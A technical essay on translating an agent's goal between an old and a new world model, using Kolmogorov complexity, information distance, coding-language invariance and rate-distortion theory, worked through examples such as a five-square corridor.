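K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that turns y into x. That program may run forever on any other input, but an agent that plans ahead needs φ(s) for every state s it might consider. *Total* conditional complexity, written CT(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that turns y into x and halts on every input.

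CT(x|y) can be far larger than K(x|y). Muchnik, Mezhirov and colleagues prove in *Game interpretation of Kolmogorov complexity* (2010) that there are strings x and y of length n for which a program of about log n bits turns y into x, but every total program that does so takes nearly n bits, about as many as a total program that ignores y and just prints x.

The proof uses a game in which an opponent lists fewer than 2^n total functions, one at a time, and we build a function f that may be undefined in places. After each of the opponent's moves, we pick a new y and set f(y) to some x that none of the functions listed so far gives for y. We never run out of strings, because there are 2^n of them and the opponent makes fewer moves than that. At the end, f turns our last y into our last x, and none of the opponent's functions does. If the opponent lists every total function of complexity below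 n, a short program given n can play both sides and so compute f, but no total function of complexity below n turns the last y into the last x.

Suppose y describes the agent's current state in M1 and x the matching state in M0. A very short program may turn y into x but never halt on the state the agent would reach by its next action.

Vereshchagin and Shen call a set S a strong model of x if a short total program turns x into S. They show that this is nearly equivalent to S being one of the groups in a simple partition of strings. A map from new states to old ones also partitions the new states, with one group for each old state it uses. For some strings, requiring strong models excludes the blocks defined by counting halting programs and keeps a more natural model. For others, which they call "strange", it also excludes the models with the best combination of complexity and size.

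The chain rule fails for total programs, as *Some properties of antistochastic strings* (2014) shows, so the formula for the excess no longer applies. But the constant map still reaches the minimum. It is a total function, and running one total program after another gives a total program, so the argument for the minimum works as before.

### Restricting both the maps and the residual

We have to restrict how the residual uses the map as well as the maps themselves, because almost any reasonable class of maps includes a constant map and some kind of reversal. Epstein reaches the same conclusion about two-part codes in general, which he says need "substantial limitations" on both the models and their encodings. Ordinary statistical models already have such limits. Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, point out that computable probability distributions can imitate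 a universal computer, while simpler classes such as Markov chains, which predict each symbol from the last few, have a much more rigid form. A short program can print the whole numbers one after another in binary, but no Markov chain compresses the result well. We therefore learn something about the data from a good total when the models are Markov chains, but very little when any finite set can be a model, because nearly every string then has a good total.

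We could also limit the programs' running time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) choose the model that gives the shortest two-part code among those that run within a given time, and count the bits in that model as the structure in the data. The amount of structure then depends on the time limit. In Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules update a grid of cells, an observer with unlimited time can simulate every cell, while one with less time does better to learn which shapes appear and how they move. If we chose maps this way, two agents with the same M0 and M1 but different computing power could end up with different goals.

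A time limit wouldn't exclude the reversed map, because reversing the old states is quick. The hand-made code for the corridor does exclude it, because Bob always steps from the old square the map gives him and can't undo the reversal first. If naming any of the 1,024 maps takes ten bits, the total is 41 bits for the reversed map and 60 for the best constant map, compared with 31 for sending M1 outright and 28 for merging an end pair.

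By fixing what Bob does, we have already decided that a good map preserves the effects of actions. We could also have required it to match natural latents, which are variables that can be worked out from any of several separate parts of the world. If we had instead let Bob use the map only to predict sensor readings, all eight ways of sending the three middle squares of the new corridor to the two middle squares of the old one would have had the same total.

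## One-directional conditional complexity and the symmetric information distance

With unrestricted programs, no map can bring the total much below K(M1|M0). Translating a utility function goes the other way, from new states to old ones, so the matching quantity is K(M0|M1), the number of bits needed to rebuild the old model from the new one. The two quantities can be very different. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, point out that turning a blank canvas into the *Mona Lisa* takes a far longer description than the reverse.

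Suppose the old model takes 1,000 bits, and an agent might replace it with either of two new models. Model A takes 5,000 bits, and K(M0|A) is 50. Model B takes 1,500 bits, and K(M0|B) is 600. By the chain rule,

K(M0) + K(A|M0) = K(A) + K(M0|A)

up to a logarithmic term. K(A|M0) is therefore about 5,000 + 50 − 1,000 = 4,050 bits, and K(B|M0) is about 1,500 + 600 − 1,000 = 1,100 bits.

We can think of K(M1|M0) as what the agent has learned and K(M0|M1) as what it has lost. An agent that adopts A learns 4,050 bits and loses 50, while one that adopts B learns 1,100 and loses 600. The amount learned minus the amount lost is K(M1) − K(M0), whatever the models have in common.

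K(M0|M1) also gives a lower bound, up to a constant, on the length of an exact map. Call φ exact if it reaches every old state and M0 correctly predicts, in its own terms, every transition and reading of M1. We can then rebuild M0 from M1 and φ. For each old state, we pick any new state that φ sends to it and look up what happens to that new state in M1. So K(M0|M1) ≤ K(φ) + c, where c is a constant. An exact map from B to M0 would take at least about 600 bits, while one from A might take as few as 50. But a small K(M0|M1) doesn't guarantee that a short exact map exists. If A describes a library that holds a textbook of the old physics, a short program could copy M0 out of the book without matching any of A's states to the old ones.

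### One program for both directions

Bennett, Gács and colleagues (1998), in *Information Distance*, define a symmetric distance between two objects x and y as the length of the shortest single program that outputs y when given x, and x when given y. They chose this over the sum K(x|y) + K(y|x), which is also symmetric but counts twice any information that helps with both conversions.

For example, the instruction "flip the second and third bits" turns 1100 into 1010 and 1010 into 1100. For two unrelated random strings of n bits, a list of the positions where they differ takes about n bits and converts either string into the other. Two separate programs, one for each direction, would take about 2n bits.

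A two-way program can't be shorter than K(x|y) or K(y|x), because it does both jobs. Bennett and colleagues prove that it needn't be much longer than the larger of them. Up to a logarithmic term, the information distance is

E(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}.

*Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance* (Bauwens, 2020) gives a simple version of the proof for plain programs, which need not form a prefix code. The proof sets n just above both conditional complexities. It then runs programs in parallel to list every pair of strings that can each be computed from the other by a program shorter than n bits. There are fewer than 2^n such programs, so each string appears in fewer than 2^n pairs.

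We colour each pair as it joins the list, avoiding the colours of all earlier pairs that share a string with it. Those earlier pairs use fewer than 2^(n+1) colours, so one of 2^(n+1) colours is always free, and n + 1 bits are enough to name it. The colour of the pair (x, y) serves as the two-way program. Given x, we rerun the listing until a pair appears that contains x and has this colour, then output the other string. The same procedure turns y into x.

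Rerunning the list could take an extremely long time, but the distance doesn't include running time. Bennett and colleagues point out that this is why the result is compatible with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

They also find a use for the sum K(y|x) + K(x|y), which counts both the bits a reversible computer uses up and the bits of garbage it leaves when it turns x into y. Such a computer can't simply erase information, so it uses up about K(y|x) bits and leaves about K(x|y). The sum always lies between E and 2E, up to logarithmic terms.

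### How exact the equality is

A plain program can compute n from its own length, but a prefix program must also encode n, which adds the logarithmic term. Vitányi (2017), in *Exact Expression For Information Distance*, proves that the equality holds to within a constant for plain programs.

Bennett and colleagues suspected that this was not true for prefix programs, although they hadn't looked for a counterexample. Mahmud later claimed that it was true, but Bauwens reports an error in the proof and shows that the answer depends on how far apart the strings are. If both strings have length n and E(x,y) is at least 1.01 log2 n, the equality holds to within a constant. For strings of a million bits, this threshold is about 20 bits. Below the threshold, the equality can fail. For every n, there are two strings of length n whose shortest two-way program is longer than E(x,y) by an amount that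 grows like log log n. Telling the program which of the two strings it has received doesn't help. For strings of different lengths, the gap is at most of the order of log log K(x,y).

So the formula is more accurate for distant strings than for close ones. It is also more accurate for plain programs than for prefix programs, although prefix programs usually give cleaner results, and the distance defined with plain programs violates the triangle inequality by more than a constant.

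None of this affects the comparison of A with B, whose distances from M0 differ by 2,950 bits. But an unspecified constant could easily exceed the 0.43-bit difference between the maps for the corridor.

### The metric properties and universality

A metric is zero only between identical objects, has the same value in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. E has these properties up to an additive constant. The triangle inequality holds because we can get from x to z by running a program that turns x into y and then one that turns y into z, so

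K(z|x) ≤ K(y|x) + K(z|y) + c.

This inequality also limits what an agent loses if it changes models more than once. If M2 later replaces M1, then K(M0|M2) is at most K(M0|M1) + K(M1|M2) + c. All three complexities are of an older model given a newer one, so the agent doesn't need a symmetric distance for this limit.

Bennett and colleagues also prove that E is, up to a constant, the smallest of a large class of distances. The class contains every metric D that a program can approximate from above and that satisfies the normalisation condition

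Σ 2^(−D(x,y)) ≤ 1 for every x,

where the sum runs over all y other than x. This is the Kraft inequality again. It allows at most 2^d objects within distance d of x, and so excludes trivial metrics such as one that puts any two different objects at distance 1. It also excludes the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of equal length differ. A string of 1,000 bits has 1,000 neighbours at Hamming distance 1, which already bring the sum to 500. If we instead count the bits needed to list the differing positions, the condition holds, and in the code that Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues use, one flipped bit in 1,000 gives a distance of about 45.

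The universality theorem says that for every D in this class there is a constant c such that

E(x,y) ≤ D(x,y) + c for all x and y.

This holds because, for each x, D satisfies the Kraft inequality, so some prefix code gives each y a codeword of about D(x,y) bits. A program can approximate D from above, so a fixed program can decode these codewords when given x. K(y|x) is therefore at most D(x,y) plus a constant, and by symmetry so is K(x|y). Li, Chen and colleagues note in *The Similarity Metric* that the proof never uses the triangle inequality, so D doesn't have to be a metric.

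If any distance in the class puts two objects close together, E does too. A photograph and its negative have the largest possible Hamming distance, but their information distance is tiny because "invert every pixel" converts each into the other. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* presents this flexibility as an advantage in a measure of psychological similarity, since it lets a mind align two representations in any way.

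When we translate a goal, however, we need to determine the alignment. Swapping heads and tails takes as few bits as inverting the pixels, and it reverses the goal of an agent that wants heads.

### The normalised distance

E also depends heavily on size. The bacteria *E. coli* and *H. influenzae* are closely related, but their genomes have about 4.8 million and 1.8 million base pairs. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues point out that E would place *H. influenzae* closer to *A. fulgidus*, a more remote species whose genome has 2.18 million. The normalised information distance corrects for this by dividing by the complexity of the more complex object:

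e(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The normalized information distance runs from 0 to 1 and is still a metric, up to small errors. Dividing the information distance by string length instead would break the triangle inequality, and dividing it by K(x,y) would give two unrelated objects of equal complexity a distance of 1/2 when it should be 1. In practice, people replace K with the output length of an ordinary compression program.

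| Bits | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| K(M1) | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Lost, K(M0\|M1) | 50 | 600 |
| Learned, K(M1\|M0) | 4,050 | 1,100 |
| Information distance (the larger) | 4,050 | 1,100 |
| Sum | 4,100 | 1,700 |
| Shared with M0 | 950 | 400 |
| Normalised distance | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Both the raw and the normalised distance put B closer to the old model, although recovering the old model takes twelve times as many bits from B as from A. Normalising doesn't reverse the order because, as Li and colleagues explain, 1 − e is the number of shared bits per bit of the more complex object. A shares 950 of its 5,000 bits with M0, or 19%, while B shares 400 of its 1,500, or 27%. A model of 5,000 bits can't share more than 1,000 bits with M0, so its normalised distance is at least 0.8 even if it contains all of M0. B would still have a smaller normalised distance than A if it had kept only 300 bits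 of M0. Li and colleagues' earlier version, which divides the sum by K(x,y), gives nearly equal distances of 0.812 for A and 0.810 for B.

We could take the smaller of the two conditional complexities instead of the larger. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues describe a question-answering system that does this, using counts of web pages to estimate the distances. When the question was which city is by Lake Washington, the normalised distance favoured Bellevue (0.47) over Seattle (0.57), because most web pages about Seattle have nothing to do with the lake. When they used the smaller complexity and normalised to match, Seattle came out slightly closer (0.43, against 0.45 for Bellevue), which was the answer they wanted.

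The same change would favour A, at 50 bits against 600, but it picks the right direction only when the new model is more complex than the old one. If the new model were nearly empty, the smaller quantity would be K(M1|M0), which is close to zero even though the agent has lost nearly everything. This measure also fails the triangle inequality, because any two models are close to a nearly empty one, however different they are from each other.

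### Which direction matters for a goal

The translated utility U(φ(s)) depends only on distinctions already present in the old model. Most of the 4,050 bits that the agent learns by adopting A may be irrelevant to its goal, and there is no obvious reason to count them against A. This favours K(M0|M1) over any symmetric measure.

De Blanc nevertheless requires each model to reproduce the other, using φ and its approximate inverse φ⁻¹. One reason is that this rules out some trivial maps. Suppose the old model of the lamp has a third state, "burnt out", which no press can change, and that the lamp is in the closed cupboard, where the sensor always reads "dark". A map that sends every new state to "burnt out" makes no mistakes when M0 predicts in its own terms, because the lamp is burnt out before and after each press. If M1 must also reproduce M0, the map fails completely, because in M0 a press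 turns an unlit lamp on, and under this map that never happens. The divergence in de Blanc's criterion is then infinite.

Asking only that M1 reproduce M0 isn't enough either. That test starts from the new states that φ⁻¹ picks out and looks one step ahead. If M1 has a region that these steps never reach, φ can map the states there to arbitrary old states without affecting the score. The terms that require M0 to reproduce M1 check φ at every new state.

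But those terms also penalise detail. De Blanc multiplies his two matrices for the corridor to see how well a round trip recovers the starting square. From the old squares to the new model and back, the probabilities of returning to the same square are 1, 0.85, 0.86 and 1. Starting from the new squares, they are 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0.72 and 1. De Blanc describes both products as close to an identity matrix, but the middle square's 0.28 is far from 1.

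Apart from rounding, the two sets of probabilities have the same sum, about 3.7. The two sums are equal for any φ and φ⁻¹, and they can't exceed the number of old states. With five new squares and four old ones, the average chance of returning to a new square is therefore at most 80%. With 1,000 new states and two old ones, it is at most 0.2%, however good the map is.

This limit is the same for every map between the same two models, so it matters little when we are choosing a map. It is a much bigger problem when we compare different new models, as we did with A and B.

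Information distance supports only comparisons of that second kind. Once M0 and M1 are fixed, E(M0,M1) has the same value whether the agent uses the intended map, its reversal or a constant map. De Blanc's criterion is also symmetric, but it scores pairs of maps, so minimising it produces a φ.

The two-way program doesn't contain a map that we could extract, either. In the proof it is just a colour, which depends on the order in which pairs of strings were added to a list. Bennett and colleagues show that when K(x|y) and K(y|x) are equal, their conversion program shares almost no information with x alone or with y alone. To choose a map by its description length, we have to describe φ itself, and the result depends on the language we use.

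## How the choice of coding language decides near-ties

The length of a map depends on the language we write it in. By the invariance theorem, switching from one universal machine to another changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits. Grünwald credits the theorem to Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff, who proved it independently in the 1960s. The theorem makes Kolmogorov complexity usable for long strings, but it doesn't help much when we have to choose between two maps whose totals are close.

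### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines. U can imitate any machine, so there is a string w, an interpreter for V, that makes U treat whatever follows as V would: U(wp) = V(p) for every program p. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then wp prints x on U. Therefore

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a,

where a is the length of w. In the same way, an interpreter for U on V, of length b, gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b. Neither a nor b depends on x, and the same argument works for conditional complexities.

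*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that complexities measured on different reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is practically the same on all of them. But for a map that takes only 400 bits, a difference of hundreds of bits is comparable to the map's whole length.

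To compare two maps, we add K(φ) and K(M1|M0, φ) for each. If we move from U to V, the total for the better map can grow by up to 2b, since each term may have to include the interpreter, and the total for the other map can shrink by up to 2a. The gap can therefore shrink by up to 2(a + b). With interpreters of 100 bits each, a ranking is certain to survive only if the gap exceeds 400 bits. This is the worst case. Many changes of language lengthen both descriptions by about the same amount, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

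Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Let s be a string of a million coin tosses and U_nice an ordinary universal machine. U_bad prints s when its program is the single digit 0. When the program begins with 1, U_bad runs the rest of it on U_nice. U_bad is also universal, but s has complexity 1 on it instead of about a million. We can build a machine that does the same for any map, with every other program becoming one bit longer.

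Building the intended map into the coding language this way doesn't make it clearly better than the constant map. The constant map's residual program can also call the built-in map, so the total description length falls for both. The lower bound for unrestricted programs holds on every universal machine, and only its constant changes. To make the intended map clearly the shortest, we would also have to make every other program very long.

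### When more data helps

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the zeros followed by ones are simpler. After a run of zeros, the natural machine predicts another zero, but the theory gives no reason to favour that prediction. The usual reply is that the predictions converge as data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) therefore treats the choice of machine as a problem only for short sequences, for which we can always find a machine that predicts any continuation we want.

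This reply works for maps that predict differently. Suppose the residual describes the agent's history under a fixed decoding rule, so that only the length of the map depends on the machine. Switching machines can then reduce one map's lead over the other by at most a + b, or 200 bits in our example. If one map saves a hundredth of a bit per step, it gains 200 bits on the other every 20,000 steps, and eventually switching between these two machines cannot reverse the ranking. If both maps make the same predictions, the lead never grows.

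### The corridor with assumed error rates

An ordinary change of code reverses the ranking for the corridor. In the original hand-made code, merging an end pair gave a total of 20.27 bits, and merging an inner pair gave 20.71. Alice stated the number of exceptions and then listed their positions.

Suppose she and Bob instead agree beforehand on the probability that each entry is an exception, 0.2 for a transition and 0.01 for a reading. They might do this if they trusted the old model more about what each square looks like than about where each step leads. A wrong transition now takes log2(1/0.2) ≈ 2.32 bits and a right one 0.32. A wrong reading takes 6.64 bits and a right one 0.014. The rest of the code stays the same.

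| Bits for | Merging an end pair | Merging an inner pair |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the map | 2 | 2 |
| Which transitions are exceptions | 5.219 | 7.219 |
| Correct old squares | 1.585 | 3.170 |
| Which readings are exceptions | 6.702 | 0.072 |
| Correct readings | 1 | 0 |
| Position inside the merged pair | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **20.51** | **16.46** |

The inner merges now have the shorter total by 4.04 bits, which corresponds to odds of 16.5 to 1. Both of them give utility 1 to the right-hand square alone, the answer de Blanc prefers, but we got this answer by choosing the rates. If we exchange the two rates, the end merges have the shorter total by 5.2 bits. In general, with rate p for transitions and q for readings, the inner merges have the shorter total exactly when

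(1 − q)/q > 1.5 × (1 − p)/p.

For p = 0.2, the ranking changes at q = 1/7. We can't estimate the right rates from the corridor, because the number of mistakes M0 makes depends on which map we use to count them.

The original code also left an exact tie between the two end merges, which a code based on formulas would break. If we number the squares from the left, as before, the map that merges squares 4 and 5 is φ(s) = min(s, 4), and the map that merges squares 1 and 2 is φ(s) = max(s − 1, 1), which is slightly longer. The agent would therefore pick the map that spreads its goal over two squares. If we number both corridors from the right, the formulas swap, and the agent picks the map that keeps its goal on one square.

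### A corridor whose ends look alike

Now suppose that both ends of the corridor give the same reading, "end", and that the agent has new motors with two unlabelled commands. The map must then match one command to "left" in M0 and the other to "right". De Blanc assumes that the commands and readings never change, and mentions replaced motors and sensors only as a problem for others to work on.

Any map for this corridor has a mirror image, formed by exchanging old square 1 with 4, old square 2 with 3, and "left" with "right". This exchange leaves M0 unchanged, so the mirror image produces the same number of exceptions, in the same places. De Blanc's criterion also gives both maps the same score. But if the original puts the goal at the right-hand end, the mirror image puts it at the left-hand end. An agent that picked the mirror image would walk to the wrong end of the corridor and stay there,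 even though all its predictions would be correct.

Either of de Blanc's assumptions is enough to rule this out. If the ends look different, the mirror image gets their readings wrong. If the commands keep their meaning, a mirrored map that merges new squares 2 and 3 gets all ten transitions wrong.

We could also break the tie through the code for the commands. If we assume a 99% chance that the new commands come in the same order as the old ones, keeping the order takes 0.014 bits and swapping them takes 6.64 bits. That may be a sensible assumption about how engineers wire motors, but the agent couldn't learn it from M0 and M1, however long it walked the corridor.

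### Agents with badly chosen priors

Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. When this weighting is used only to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine used to measure simplicity changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this guarantee does not extend to AIXI's actions.

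One machine reads m extra random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. On average over the possible bits, no action affects what happens, so every policy is optimal for an agent that lives m steps. The constant map has a similar effect on an agent's goal.

Their "dogmatic prior" does more harm. It can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. If the policy's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above a threshold ε, the agent never departs. It also never learns that departing wouldn't end its rewards, because this environment and the normal ones look the same to an agent that follows the policy. In a task that rewards correctly predicted bits, such a prior can keep AIXI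 on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

Maps that agree on every prediction leave the agent in a position similar to AIXI's, because no evidence could move it away from its starting preference. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp as a partial remedy for AIXI's problem. It is an agent with added exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine is used. Exploration lets an agent test a threat by disobeying once, but no action in the closed cupboard can test whether "dim" really means "off".

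### Looking for a natural machine

Allowing only natural machines would exclude U_bad, which looks contrived, but it may not settle near-ties. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) expresses the hope that the constants between natural programming languages are small enough to give stable values, but a constant that is small for a long text may still exceed the gap between two maps. Neither of our codes for the corridor is unnatural, yet switching between them shifts a 0.43-bit gap by about 4.5 bits.

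We might call a machine natural if it needs only a short interpreter to run programs written for some standard machine. The dogmatic prior passes this test. By Leike and Hutter's bound, its machine needs about −log2 ε bits to run the standard one, or about seven bits when ε is 0.01. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad prior, the Gödel prior, whose machine needs no extra bits. We could also require that the standard machine need only a short interpreter to run the other machine's programs. For the dogmatic prior, that interpreter has to include the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is very short, so the prior can pass this test too. As Leike and Hutter point out, these tests only move the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

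Müller tried to do without a standard machine, on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading a single bit, but U_nice has to read all of s before it can imitate U_bad. After a machine reads a bit, we can treat it as a new machine acting on the remaining input. Müller studies a random walk that uses random bits to move between machines in this way and stays among the universal ones. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, we could use them as probabilities for the machines and average complexities over all of them.

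Müller builds an endless chain of universal machines in which the chance of moving from the i-th machine to the next is 1 − 2^(−i). The product of these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least that chance of following the chain forever. The walk therefore can't settle into stable frequencies over the full set of universal machines.

Some smaller sets of machines have stable frequencies, but there is no unique best set. If we apply any computable renaming of output strings to every machine in a set, the renamed machines imitate each other exactly as the originals did, so we have as much reason to call them natural. Müller's example is the microscopic state of a gas, which we could write down with the positions first or the velocities first. A string that is simple in one format may be less simple in the other. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove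 the constants must fail because of this ambiguity. This symmetry argument doesn't prove that every attempt fails, but it's hard to see how we could define away the ambiguity without treating some names as better than others.

Success might not have helped much with translating goals. Müller proves that if a suitable set of machines contains the renamed version of each of its members, a string and its renamed version have the same probability. For example, in a set closed under exchanging 0s and 1s, 10111 is exactly as probable as 01000. A measure that treated the two ends of our corridor symmetrically would make every map tie exactly with its mirror image. De Blanc's requirement that labels shouldn't matter has the same effect.

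### Near-ties in every reasonable language

Armstrong and Mindermann ask only that a language can express a few simple operations briefly, and they leave "natural language" undefined. These operations turn one explanation of a person's behaviour into another, for example by reversing the signs of both planner and reward. A language is "c-reasonable" if the operations never add more than c bits, where c is a number that seems intuitively low enough.

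In any c-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest explanation. These include the zero-reward pair and a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude them, because the zero-reward pair, for instance, runs about as fast as the policy itself. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward to have comparable complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a degenerate explanation can still be built by dividing the states in two and using a different degenerate pair on each half.

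They also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is longer than these. It has to include, for example, the reason an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. The behaviour alone doesn't supply this information, so a description of the intended pair has to include it.

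We can apply the same test to maps by calling a language reasonable if reversing the order of the old states adds at most c bits to a map's length. Reversing them twice restores the original, so the lengths of a map and its reversal differ by at most c bits. Either can be the shorter one, depending on which reasonable language we choose. We could exclude the reversal by choosing a language that needs hundreds of bits to express it, but it would be strange for a language to need that many bits to count backwards.

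### Using a language the agent already has

The designers could agree on one machine before the agent changes its model. The result would then be reproducible, and nobody could pick the machine afterwards to get a preferred answer, but this gives us no reason to think the answer is right. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a stricter practice in algorithmic information theory, where researchers only prove theorems that hold for every universal machine. An agent could adopt a milder version by trying several ordinary codes and treating two maps as tied when the codes rank them differently. Under this rule, the inner and end merges of the corridor would be tied.

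A more ambitious reply is to let what the agent or its designers already know serve as the language. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) replace simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", which is everything the observer already has. For example, someone who has memorised *Hamlet* needs only the title to reproduce the play, while someone without it needs the full text, perhaps compressed. Formally, a program can look things up in a store of background information. If that store holds an interpreter for another language, the program can point to the interpreter instead of including it, so the choice of machine matters less. They prove that no predictor can do much better than this scheme unless its own code contains information about the data that the background lacks.

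For maps, the natural background is M0. We would then count K(φ|M0) instead of K(φ), and a map that uses M0's own categories would have a shorter description. This seems right for translating a goal, since the designers wrote the goal in those categories. But the guarantee concerns only predictions, so it doesn't help us choose between two maps that predict equally well. M0 doesn't break the mirror tie either, because it has the same symmetry. To break the tie, the background would have to include something from outside the model, such as a drawing of the corridor with the goal marked on it, or a human prior over maps.

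A further difficulty with stating maps in human words is that the agent must first know which parts of M1 the words refer to, and for that it needs a map. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. One possible program for Alice estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she is likely to win, so she seems to want the money. Another estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if she is likely to lose, so she seems to want Bob to win. We can tell the programs apart by their variable names, but only if the names mean what they appear to mean.

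### The code as a prior

The newer versions of MDL that Grünwald describes use a single code for a whole family of hypotheses, rather than a code for each one, with a penalty that depends on how many distinguishable hypotheses the family contains. They could help us compare families of maps. But maps that make identical predictions count as indistinguishable, so these versions can't help us choose between them.

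We could instead accept that the choice of code is subjective. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any probability distribution can be read as a preference for simplicity under its matching code. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) likewise treats the choice of machine as a way to encode what the observer already knows. It reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. The paper proposes taking the universe as the reference machine and measuring a message by the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. Everyone would then have the same measure, but a map that a small device can compute may not be the one the designers meant.

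Subjective priors are easiest to accept when evidence can correct them. Two statisticians who start with different priors will often nearly agree once they have seen enough data. But suppose one designer of the corridor agent assumes error rates of 0.2 for transitions and 0.01 for readings, and another assumes the reverse. If the residual describes M1's tables, they will still disagree after the agent has walked the corridor a million times, because the tables haven't changed. They could settle it by asking which squares they meant when they wrote the goal.

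## Maps that lose detail: the rate-distortion version

Most new models are finer than the models they replace, so the map has to send many new states to one old state and discard the differences between them. The objective L(φ) still counts all of this detail, whether or not it is relevant to the goal, because Bob has to rebuild M1 exactly.

Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded, does not require exact recovery. We choose a measure of how much each kind of loss matters, then look for the map that keeps the fewest bits without losing too much by that measure.

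### Rate and distortion

Let S be the new state, drawn with known probabilities, and let Z be the coarse label that replaces it. The rate is the mutual information I(S;Z), which is the average number of bits that knowing Z saves in describing S. If each state always gets the same label, the rate is simply the average code length of the labels under the best code. The distortion d(s,z) is a number we choose to express how bad it is to replace s with z. The rate-distortion function is

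R(D) = min I(S;Z) subject to E[d(S,Z)] ≤ D,

where E is the average and the minimum runs over all ways of assigning labels, including random ones.

For tosses of a fair coin, let the distortion be the fraction of tosses we get wrong. Then R(0) is one bit per toss. If we accept 11% errors, R falls to half a bit, and if we accept 50% it falls to zero, because we can always guess heads.

Shannon proved that no code for n independent states can reach an average distortion of D with fewer than nR(D) bits, and that codes for long sequences come as close to this limit as we like. We can therefore reach a rate far below one bit per state only by encoding many states together.

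Instead of fixing D, we can minimise

I(S;Z) + β E[d(S,Z)].

The multiplier β sets how many bits one unit of distortion counts for, so a larger β gives a finer map. A two-part code needs no such multiplier because both of its terms are already in bits. In the rate-distortion version, someone has to choose both β and d, because neither M0 nor M1 determines them.

### The information bottleneck

One popular choice of distortion is lost prediction. We pick a variable Y, such as the next sensor reading, and let d(s,z) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions of Y from s and from z. The average distortion is then I(S;Y) − I(Z;Y), the information about Y that the label loses. The first term doesn't depend on the map, so we can minimise

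I(S;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

This is the information bottleneck. A label can't carry more information about Y than about S, so when β is 1 or less, no map does better than the constant map, which scores zero.

Suppose M0 describes a machine as either "safe" or "harmful", and the agent's goal is to keep it safe. In M1 the machine has 1,024 equally likely states, and only one of them is harmful. M1 also describes a light in the same room that is on half the time, independently of the machine. At each step the sensor shows whether the light is on and whether the machine clicks. The machine clicks 10% of the time in a safe state and 50% of the time in the harmful one.

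A flag that marks the harmful state takes

(1/1024) log2 1024 + (1023/1024) log2(1024/1023) ≈ 0.011 bits per step.

When the machine is in the harmful state, knowing this improves the prediction of clicks by about 0.74 bits on average. But this happens so rarely that the flag saves only about 0.0007 bits per step. If we measure the lost prediction in bits, four possible maps compare as follows:

| What the map keeps | Rate | Lost prediction | Total, β = 10 | Total, β = 20 |
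|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.0007 | 10.0072 | 20.0144 |
| The light | 1 | 0.0007 | **1.0072** | 1.0144 |
| The harmful state | 0.0112 | 1 | 10.0112 | 20.0112 |
| Both | 1.0112 | 0 | 1.0112 | **1.0112** |

With β = 10, the best of these maps keeps the light, which is irrelevant to the goal, and drops the flag, even though the light takes about 90 times as many bits as the flag. Adding the flag lowers the total only when β is above about 15.6. If the machine clicked equally often in every state, adding the flag would not lower the total at any β.

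### Bits for labels and bits for the map

The rate doesn't include the bits needed to state the map. Suppose we sort the machine's 1,024 states into two equal groups. The labels take one bit per step whether the rule is "the first half of the list" or a patternless assignment that takes about 1,019 bits to write down. A two-part code counts the rule once and the labels at every step, while the information bottleneck counts only the labels. So for the coin in the sealed box, the information bottleneck can't favour "heads if the side with the face points up" over a patternless way of sorting the microscopic states into two groups of the same size.

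The difference matters less for the harmful state. Naming one state out of 1,024 takes ten bits, and after about 900 steps the labels have taken more than that.

Mollica (2024), in *A note on complexity in efficient communication analyses of semantic typology*, compares two measures of how complex a language's colour or kinship terms are. Some researchers use the terms' rate, and others use the length of their definitions. Mollica argues that the two measures agree, on average and in the long run, under four assumptions: each meaning has exactly one word, the speaker has a single object in mind, the language of definitions can express every category, and the listener considers all objects in a category equally likely. In simulations with objects that had four yes-or-no features, the best vocabularies by rate were generally close to the best by definition length.

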